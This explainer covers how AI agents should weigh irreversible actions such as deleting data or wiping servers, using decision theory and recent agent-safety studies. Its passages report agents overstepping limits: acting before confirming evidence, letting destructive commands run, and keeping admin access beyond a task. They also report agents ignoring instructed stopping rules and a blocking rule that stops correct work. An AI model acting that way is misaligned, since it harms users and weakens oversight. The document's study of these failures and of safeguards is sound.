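Better information spreads people's later beliefs further apart, since a precise answer moves them more than a vague one, but the average belief stays the same. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output, and doing the same with a concave function lowers it. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved, knowing that nobody can turn a highway back into a farm. The value of leaving one more acre unpaved is a convex function of the planner's beliefs, so the planner should leave more farmland when better information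 is on its way.

The prospect of better information can lead people to save less, even though saving keeps options open. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has more reason to keep money available, but will also invest it more wisely, and so needs less of it to be equally well off. Epstein finds that the second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly people dislike proportional losses, is above 1. Suppose a saver with a risk aversion of 2 spreads spending over three periods, values each period equally and earns nothing on the first period's savings. An investment in the second period will either halve or double the money, with equal probability. If the saver won't know which before investing, the best choice is to save 67.9% of the initial wealth. If the saver will know, the best choice is to save slightly less, 67.6%.

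*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that such exceptions are rare. Epstein's standard formula for preferences uses one number for dislike of both risk and uneven spending over time. When Narain, Hanemann and Fisher separated the two in simulations, savings fell only if people strongly preferred steady spending, whatever their attitude to risk. This exception disappears if a decision-maker mainly cares about total benefits over time.

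Narain and colleagues also question another of Epstein's exceptions, in which a firm orders machines now and hires workers later, after learning more about prices. The prospect of better information can lead the firm to order more machines or fewer. They reply that fewer machines are not always the more flexible choice. When workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still adjust its output by hiring. When they can't, the firm needs more machines to produce a wide range of output. By that measure, the firm does become more flexible in both cases. The reply is persuasive about the firm, but it depends on redefining flexibility, and the savings exception still stands.

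The prospect of better information never weakens the case for waiting when an agent is deciding whether to delete one volume, but it can when the agent is deciding how much of a budget to spend now. A general rule to stay flexible whenever more information is coming would therefore sometimes be wrong.

### Whose options count?

The planner in Fisher and Hanemann's model acts on behalf of the public, so the calculation includes everyone's gains and losses. An agent usually works for one person or team, but its actions affect others. In the storage example, the team that pays the bill saves 10, while a colleague bears the loss of 50, so the agent has to include the colleague's loss to get the right answer. If it counted only the team's money, deletion would be worth 10 whether or not anyone needed the data, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

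The people who give something up to keep an option open are often not the ones who benefit. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, point out that many endangered species live in tropical forests that poor people clear for food and fuel. Much of the benefit from preserving those species would go to agriculture, industry and medicine in rich countries. Preservation might therefore be worth its cost overall and still be unfair to the people who give up the land, unless someone compensates them. Similarly, an agent that postpones every deletion may protect its colleagues but leave a team paying the bill it was supposed to cut.

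An agent's own options have value only if they serve the people it works for, and those people should decide whether to keep them open. For example, an agent might keep administrator access to a company's systems after finishing a task because the access could be useful later, but this leaves the company with less control over those systems.

People also have to know about an option to benefit from it. If the agent keeps the volume for another month but tells nobody, the colleague who needs the data won't know to claim it. The agent will have paid for another month of storage without learning whether anyone needs the data.

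The value of an option also depends on whether people are asked what they would pay to keep it or what they would accept to give it up. Fisher and Hanemann note that these amounts can differ unless money can fully replace what would be lost. A colleague might pay only 15 to save the volume but demand 50 to give it up. With a loss of 15, *p(L − b)* is 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should delete the volume at once. With a loss of 50, it should ask first. If the data belongs to the colleague, 50 seems the fairer figure, because people should not have to pay to keep what is theirs.

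No sum of money can replace a patient's life, so doctors can't calculate the value of another week of treatment this way. They can still ask the same questions: how likely the week is to reveal a mistake, how bad that mistake would be, and how much of a burden the week would be for the patient. The last two answers depend on the patient's values.

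## When is the evidence strong enough to act?

In the storage example, the agent should ask around before deleting the volume because there is a 10% chance that someone needs it. A different probability may change the best choice. Let *p* be the probability that someone needs the volume. With the same figures as before (a saving of 10, a loss of 50 and a cost of 1 for asking), deleting now is worth 10 − 50*p*, asking first is worth 9 − 10*p*, and keeping the volume for good is worth 0.

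| Probability that someone needs the volume | Best choice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.025 | Delete it now |
| Between 0.025 and 0.9 | Ask first, then decide |
| Above 0.9 | Keep it without asking |

The 0.025 threshold is eight times stricter than the 0.2 that would apply if the agent could not ask. Above 0.9, the answer would allow a deletion so rarely that the burden of asking outweighs the benefit.

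Doctors have long used a model with the same three zones, which Pauker and Kassirer set out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment when a disease is unlikely, treats when it is likely enough, and orders a test in between. The boundaries depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

Suppose that asking around misses one needed volume in five, perhaps because the owner is on leave, but never raises a false alarm. At a 10% chance of need, the agent would then wrongly delete the volume 2% of the time. Each wrong deletion has a net loss of 40, which lowers the average value of asking by 0.8, from 8 to 7.2. The middle zone also shrinks from both ends, to between about 3% and 50%. If the chance of need is 60%, the agent should keep the volume without asking, because even if nobody claimed it,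 there would be a 23% chance that someone needed it, which is too high for deletion.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that if the agent's belief stays fixed while the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice can move from acting to checking and, if the check is imperfect, eventually to declining without a check. For a volume with a 10% chance of being needed and the imperfect check above, the agent should delete at once if the loss would be under 22.5, ask if it would be between 22.5 and 410, and keep the volume without asking if it would be higher.

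Wang and colleagues also built software that applies this reasoning to facts an agent remembers from earlier sessions, such as a shipping address. When they varied only the size of the loss in one simulation, the software checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. Its rate of harmful actions in the high-loss cases was 0%, compared with 64.2% for a version that ignored the size of the loss. In a second simulated environment, 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action.

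Many checks give a graded result, such as the number of months since anyone read the volume. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors test too rarely if they treat a graded test as a yes-or-no test with fixed accuracy. The best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An agent might accept six months of disuse for a volume that is probably abandoned, but require three years for one that someone probably needs.

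### Wald's sequential test

An agent that can make several weak observations needs a stopping rule, which says when to stop gathering evidence and decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described the classic one, the sequential probability ratio test. For the storage volume it works as follows:

1. Choose two tolerable error rates: α, the chance of deleting a volume that someone needs, and β, the chance of keeping one that nobody needs.
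2. After each observation, work out its likelihood ratio in favour of the volume being abandoned.
3. Add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, which has the same effect as multiplying the ratios together.
4. Delete the volume if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), and keep it if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, make another observation.

Suppose the agent asks one team leader after another whether the work that used the volume is over. Each leader says yes 75% of the time if the volume is abandoned and 25% of the time if someone needs it. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a no has 1/3. In the table, the agent accepts a 10% chance of wrongly keeping an abandoned volume.

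| Tolerance for wrongly deleting | Combined ratio required | Consecutive yes answers required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18 | 3 (ratio 27) |
| 1% | 90 | 5 (ratio 243) |
| 0.1% | 900 | 7 (ratio 2,187) |

Making the tolerance fifty times stricter takes only four more yes answers, because each one triples the ratio. The requirement for keeping the volume hardly changes, and three consecutive no answers are enough in every row. The agent can therefore require much stronger evidence for the irreversible choice than for the reversible one.

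Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But the mathematics does not determine which error rates to accept, and Wald left that choice to the investigator in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945).

An agent that looks only one check ahead may stop gathering evidence too early. If one confirmation wouldn't justify a deletion but three would, the agent may judge the first check worthless. In one configuration, Wang and colleagues' software approved only 17% of the safe actions when it considered one check at a time, but all of them when it could also consider pairs of checks.

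### Several readings from one source

Adding the logarithms is correct only if each observation provides new evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers relying on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence, but weaker than two independent reports.

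Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for *k* readings whose errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ:

equivalent number of independent readings = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose the seven team leaders all consulted the same old wiki page, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Using the formula as a rough guide, their answers count as about 1.5 independent answers, and the combined ratio is about 5 instead of 2,187. Asking more leaders would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the ratio would stay below the 18 required for even a 5% tolerance.

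Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this correction. Each model saw six reports, three from each of two sources, and estimated the probability that a statement was true. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from one source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in almost all of the 2,976 cases. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 came that close to the same answers in 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the numbers, but an agent asking team leaders about a volume would not have them either.

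A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave repeated reports too much weight. When the second and third reports from a source only repeated the first, it treated the three as worth about 2.9 independent reports. Telling it to count each source once made its estimates much more accurate in those cases. The same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from one source had independent errors, because they then ignored useful evidence.

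*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news reports about invented people, so the models had little other evidence. A small model, phi4, accepted a false claim as true 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11% to 59%, and reached 100% when the three reports used different wording. An agent could make the same mistake with three documents that all repeat one person's guess that a volume is obsolete.

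Asking other agents for a second opinion may not solve the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their separate messages suggest. In its experiments, a model was more likely to adopt another source's error when it already considered that wrong answer plausible.

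### Convenient priors and one-sided searches

The starting probability can decide the outcome before any evidence comes in. If the agent starts with a 10% chance that someone needs the volume, two independent yes answers reduce it to 1.2%, below the 2.5% threshold for deletion. If it starts at 50%, it needs four yes answers. If it starts at 2%, it can delete the volume without asking anyone. An agent under pressure to cut the bill could therefore justify skipping every check by choosing a low enough starting probability.

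Wald's test does not use a prior, but its error rates are easy to misread. Suppose people need 900 of 1,000 volumes, and an agent tolerates a 5% chance of deleting a needed volume and a 10% chance of keeping an abandoned one. It will delete about 45 needed volumes and 90 abandoned ones, so a third of its deletions will be mistakes. Developers can avoid choosing a convenient prior by setting it in advance from a record of similar cases, such as the randomly chosen files that an agent left in place for a year.

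An agent can also collect evidence that could only support its first guess. Psychologists study this with Wason's 2-4-6 task. People are told that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, and they try to find the rule by testing other triples. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both triples fit, but they would also fit if the rule were "any increasing numbers". *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which uses similar games to test language models, explains that when a guess is too narrow, only a triple that breaks the guessed rule can expose the error. In this example, testing 1, 2, 3 would expose it.

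The agent might guess that only one project, now finished, ever used the storage volume. Everyone on that project will say that the work is over, whether or not the finance department also keeps its yearly archive there. Their answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add nothing to Wald's total, however many the agent collects. The agent has to look for users outside the project. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias in how models interpret evidence from bias in which evidence they choose to test. An agent that asks only project members could interpret every answer correctly and still miss the finance department's archive.

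### Do agents know when they are unsure?

Even a correct rule can give bad results if the agent's probabilities are wrong. If an agent estimates a 2% chance that someone will need the volume when the real chance is 10%, it will delete the volume when it should have asked first.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of being able to complete. All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing their own failures. But their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, earned more by learning to decline more often.

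In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the reviewer had to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after ordinary review | Predicted after searching for bugs |
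| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, the estimates barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the reviewer was no better at finding failures. Newer models have replaced all three, and the estimates concern success at programming, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a current agent can judge whether someone needs a file.

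Training can improve an agent's stated confidence. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent when its confidence matches the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. Before taking an irreversible action, an agent needs to know whether its current attempt is likely to fail.

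An agent may also act before it has finished investigating. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent first had to confirm that the charge was a duplicate. In tasks that required a single action, agents that acted did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. Once they had it, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

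When Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, the three agents they tested still acted in about half of the cases. In a comparison of the same cases in two formats, three combinations made the right decision at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge a proposed action, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act themselves. A written test of an agent's judgement can therefore greatly overstate how carefully it will act.

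### Deferring when uncertainty is high

Developers can measure an agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, instead of asking it how sure it is. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used this measure to decide when a small, cheap model should hand a decision to a larger one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the wording of the action has a high perplexity, meaning the model gave its own words low probabilities on average, the larger model chooses the action instead.

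The researchers used 100 practice episodes to set the threshold so that the agent would call the larger model about five times per episode. They tested the system in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and MiniGrid, a simple world where the agent must find a key and open a door. The table shows the share of episodes that succeeded with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

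| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Small model, with random steps passed to the large one | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Small model, with uncertain steps passed to the large one | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the small model matched the large one while handing over only about 15% of its steps. But handing over steps at random produced about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from using the better model at all. Using the uncertainty measure to choose the steps added another 3.8 percentage points, which is small given the margins of error, though it did better than random choice in every pairing of models the researchers tried.

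The design has two weaknesses for irreversible actions. The threshold depends on how often developers are willing to pay for the larger model, not on how much harm a mistake would do, so the agent defers at the same level of uncertainty whether it is opening a drawer or destroying the only copy of a file. The small model in ALFWorld also tended to become uncertain late in an episode, after it had already gone wrong. Deferring at that point can still rescue a household task, but it is too late if the mistake was a deletion.

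### Are such precise probabilities available?

An agent can use the three zones even if it can't tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance, because small errors near a threshold lose little value. Suppose it deletes a volume because it estimates a 2% chance that the volume will be needed. If the true chance is 4%, deletion is worth 8 and asking would have been worth 8.6. If the true chance is 20%, deletion is worth nothing and asking would have been worth 7, so the agent does have to avoid large errors.

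A fixed rule can avoid many large errors without a precise estimate, just as doctors require two unfavourable findings before they predict a poor outcome. Suppose the agent may delete a volume only after two independent checks find no user. If each check misses one needed volume in five, both will miss one in 25. When neither check finds a user, the chance that someone needs the volume is below 2.5% for any starting probability up to about 39%, so the agent needs only a rough idea of the starting probability. If the second check repeats the first, the chance stays below 2.5% only for starting probabilities up to about 11%.

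Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested rules that do not depend on a model's confidence. Their system pauses an agent when an action lacks required information, relies on something the agent has not confirmed, or needs approval that nobody has given. Across 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, missing about one in ten, and remained usable in 75% to 92% of the authorised ones.

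Writing a rule into the agent's instructions may not be enough. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning useful results. The agents recognised 97% to 100% of those results as useless, but most kept searching until they ran out of steps. When the instructions told them to answer after five useless results in a row, they followed the rule only partly or not at all. The rule worked reliably when the surrounding software enforced it by removing every option except answering. These agents searched for too long, while Lin and colleagues' agents often acted too soon, but both had trouble acting on correct judgements.

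Even an enforced evidence requirement can have a dangerous exception. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes software that postpones an action until the agent has the required evidence. After three postponements, the software lets the action proceed and records what was missing. That may be reasonable for an edit that a programmer can reverse, but not for an irreversible action such as deleting a volume.

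Fixed rules also ignore how much is at stake unless developers set different requirements for different actions. Two checks would be excessive for a blank file and may be too few for a company's only copy of its accounts. If losing a volume would cost 10,000 instead of 50, the agent could justify deleting it without a check only if the chance that someone needs it were below about 0.01%. No current evidence suggests that agents can reliably estimate a probability that small. Starting from a 10% chance, the two imperfect checks would still leave a risk of about 0.4% that the volume is needed. The average loss would be 44, more than the 10 saved by deleting the volume, so the agent should keep it or make a copy first.

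## What can an agent do when waiting is costly too?

In the storage example, the agent could ask around without making anything worse because the company had already paid the month's rent, but delay often does harm. Malicious software can spread from server to server while an agent waits for an engineer to confirm the attack. A drug may work only in the first hours of an illness. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database to ask whether to continue, the company may be left with two incomplete databases and a website that works with neither.

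An agent may not know how much of an action it has completed. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes a payment that fails before the agent learns whether the money has moved. Trying again may charge the customer twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid, so the agent has to check the account before it can safely do either.

### Irreversibility on both sides

The option argument for sparing a forest is simple because only clearing it is permanent. Pollution is harder to decide about because both emitting and spending on pollution control can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two reasons to keep options open when people expect to learn more about the damage, and these reasons support opposite policies. People may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be permanent. They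 may also want to spend less on pollution control because they can't recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

Saphores and Carr model this conflict in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. In their model, a pollutant builds up from steady emissions, decays slowly and fluctuates at random. Society can pay a fixed sum, once, to cut the emissions, and it never gets the money back. The model gives the level of pollution at which society should pay.

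When the fluctuations are small, a little more uncertainty can move that level either way. It is a reason to act sooner if the cut is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, but it can be a reason to wait if the cut is expensive. When the fluctuations are large enough, society should cut emissions at once, because damage in the model rises faster than the amount of pollutant. If damage is the square of the amount, for example, an amount certain to be 10 does damage of 100, but one equally likely to be 5 or 15 does 125 on average. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected damage from inaction without changing the cost of the cut.

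The result depends on what people are uncertain about. Saphores and Carr cite work by Robert Pindyck where the uncertainty is about how highly people will value the damage, and more uncertainty of that kind is a reason to delay. They also say their model is too simple for climate policy, partly because it ignores new technology. Economists who have estimated both effects for greenhouse gases disagree about which is larger.

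An agent can't reject an option just because it is permanent if the alternative may be permanent too. It has to compare how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle advises people to guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so universal precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". An agent instructed to "never risk irreversible harm" would have this problem with an infected server. It could not wipe the server, because that might destroy data, and it could not leave the server running, because the infection might spread.

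A weaker principle avoids the contradiction by requiring only that people not wait for certainty before acting. But as *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports, some critics find weak versions trivial, since nobody claims that certainty is necessary.

The best reply to Sunstein's objection is that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from an advocacy group, uses the example of offshore oil drilling. If the alternative to drilling is more nuclear power, both options carry serious risks. If the alternative is using less energy, the post says that drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm while using less energy carries no appreciable risk. That understates the downsides of using less energy, but the general point seems right. The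 objection defeats a rule that forbids any action with a possible harm, but not a rule that compares the harms.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* proposes the narrower rule that regulators should buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while more information arrives. The rule works for a forest that will still be there next year, but an infection on a server can spread during the wait, so the rule works there only if someone can stop the spread in the meantime.

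### A deadline that reverses the choice

Suppose an agent monitoring a company's servers at 1:00 a.m. sees signs that one of them is infected. It estimates a 30% chance that the infection is real. Wiping the server would stop the infection but destroy a day's work, a loss of 20. An engineer can check for certain whether the server is infected, at a loss of 1, and will wipe it if it is. At 2:00 the server will connect to the backup system, and an infection would then destroy the backups, a further loss of 100.

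| What the agent does | Average loss if the engineer answers at 1:30 | Average loss if the engineer answers at 3:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wipe the server now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for the engineer | 7 | 37 |
| Disconnect the server, then wait | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can only wipe or wait, it should wait for an answer at 1:30 but wipe the server if the answer will not come until 3:00. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the server is probably clean. Let *p* be the chance of infection, *C* the loss from wiping the server, *c* the cost of asking and *D* the extra damage that a real infection would do before the answer arrives. Waiting is better than wiping when

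(1 − p)C > c + pD.

The left side is the average saving from not wiping a clean server, here 14. The right side is 1 if the answer comes before the backup and 31 if it comes after. The agent should wipe the server immediately only if the chance of infection is above 95% when the answer comes before the backup, or above about 16% when it comes after.

The last row of the table assumes that the agent can disconnect the server for a loss of 3 in interrupted service. Disconnecting it protects the backups, destroys nothing and can be reversed in a moment. If the answer comes late, disconnecting cuts the average loss to 10, half the loss from wiping the server. If the answer comes early, the agent does better to wait, because disconnecting gains nothing.

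### Making the step smaller or undoable

An agent that can't afford to wait can often find a version of the action that does less permanent harm. Software engineers have several standard ways to do this:

- In a staged deletion, the agent moves a file to a holding area and deletes it for good only after a set period.
- A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, to which the agent can return.
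- A dry run reports what a command would do, without doing it.
- A compensating transaction, such as a refund, is the remedy for a compensable action.
- In a partial rollout, the agent changes one server out of a hundred and checks the result before it changes the rest.

Compensating transactions matter most in long tasks. In the standard design, which database researchers call a saga, programmers give each step its own compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a hire car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

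But undoing everything can waste good work. When a user changes a request partway through, Zhai and colleagues' software looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, and goes back only that far. In 1,008 test runs, this worked about as well as starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. Zhai and colleagues point out that the remaining losses depend on the tools. Companies can reduce them by adding cancellation functions, making actions reversible by default and moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

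Many online services already offer a way to hold an action back. In the blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The agent could read documents immediately, but its emails would remain drafts and its calendar events would stay tentative until someone approved them as a batch. Deleting data with no earlier versions would need separate approval.

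### Staging file changes with YoloFS

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the researchers could tell whether users recovered from the harm, it was permanent in 40% of cases. In response they built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. It works as follows:

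1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists for the agent every file that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list shows something wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, in case going back was itself a mistake.
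4. If a command tries to open a protected file, such as a private key for logging in to other machines, YoloFS stops it and asks the user first.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

The agent can therefore run a command, see its effects and reverse them, rather than having to predict them. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the 11 tasks involved a routine-looking command with hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

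In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of publishing software. The real files were intact because YoloFS was holding the changes for the user. But the researchers did not test whether a user would have noticed the problem, and changes that look reasonable to an agent may also look reasonable to a busy person. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were much shorter than the hundreds of changes a real task might produce.

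Claude Code also interrupted users less often with YoloFS. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it runs commands in a restricted area and asks the user only when a command needs to go outside it.

### Undoing failed repairs with STRATUS

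When a cloud service breaks down, every minute of waiting adds to the harm, and a hasty repair can make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of AI agents that repairs such failures without asking a person. The agents that detect and diagnose a problem can only read data. A repair agent can change the service, in a cycle that works like a database transaction:

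1. The repair agent records the current state of the service.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures how serious the failure is now, by a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and machines out of action.
4. If the score is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

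The score may rise during a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, it rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a faulty machine, then falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

The cycle depends on being able to undo every command. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also uses dry runs where the cloud software offers them. Chen and colleagues prove that no completed or cancelled repair leaves the service with a higher score than it had at the start, provided that undo restores the earlier state exactly and nobody else changes the service in the meantime.

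They measured how much undo helps by removing it. The table shows the results on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models are far more capable, so the comparison between versions of the system is more informative than the success rates.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Further attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
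| Further attempts, after undoing failed ones | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt, because each failure left the service harder to repair. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large. The result also shows that undo, besides limiting harm, lets an agent act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong and move on to the next if it fails. On another set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, but eight of them by restarting components. Restarting cleared the artificial faults in the test but might not clear a lasting fault in a real service.

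The guarantee covers the state of the service before and after each repair, but not what happens in between. If the score reaches 30 for five minutes, customers may lose orders in that time, and the undo agent can't recover them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a system interacts with the outside world, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

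### Planning the recovery before acting

YoloFS and STRATUS let an agent act and then reverse what went wrong. Kang and colleagues' scoring system, POLAR, looks for a plan to undo an action before the agent takes it. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete plan or if the plan scores below 0.80, so it would block a cancellable booking whose plan scored 0.75. The plan is only a hypothesis, because POLAR does not carry it out or simulate the result.

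Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For four of the six models it raised the airline score by 0.11 to 0.18, but it often lowered scores in the shop and for the stronger models. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

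The task score measures whether the agent did what the customer wanted, not how much harm POLAR prevented, so these results can't show whether the lost work was worth it. They do show that blocking actions can keep the agent from doing what the customer wanted. A weak agent that often makes mistakes may gain from a rule that stops many of its actions, while a better agent loses more because more of its blocked actions would have been correct. Kang and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but have not established it.

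### What undo cannot reach

Restoring a system does not make people forget what they have read, as with the leaked salary list. If an agent sends a password to an attacker, the company can change the password, but it can't take back whatever the attacker copied first. This is why YoloFS asks for permission before a command reads a protected file, though it lets the agent change ordinary files freely.

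An action can also set off others. A change to a database may trigger an automatic order to a supplier, which stays in force after the agent restores the database. People also make plans based on what an agent has done. miclchen gives the example of a job offer, which a company can technically withdraw, but not without serious harm. By then the candidate may have resigned from another job. Restoring an old version can itself do new harm by erasing a colleague's later edits.

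Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. miclchen notes that Gmail lets users recall an email for 30 seconds and that Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. An agent that relies on undo has to find its mistake within that time. For an email, that leaves almost no time to check anything, so saving a draft is safer than sending.

Drafts and staged changes also delay action. An hour's delay rarely matters for a newsletter, but it could defeat the purpose of a warning about an attack. The agent can also lose track of what has happened and, for example, follow up on an email that is still waiting for approval.

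### What frequent requests for approval cost

An agent can avoid deciding alone by pausing to ask a person to approve or refuse the action. Each request takes time, and a long series of them makes people less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. People seem able to object when they have something meaningful to judge, although the plans may also contain more to disagree with.

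A high approval rate could just mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was introducing to replace most of the requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

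Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. But even early in a session, more than four in five approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be that people can learn little about a command's effects from its text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine whatever the script contains.

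Earlier research on software permissions found similar behaviour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted familiar-looking consent forms out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. A company that gives the agent more freedom because of those approvals may be misreading them.

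Asking a human to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead, compared with 42% when it asked only about the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation shows how fatigue could reverse the effect of extra checks, but not how many requests a real person can handle.

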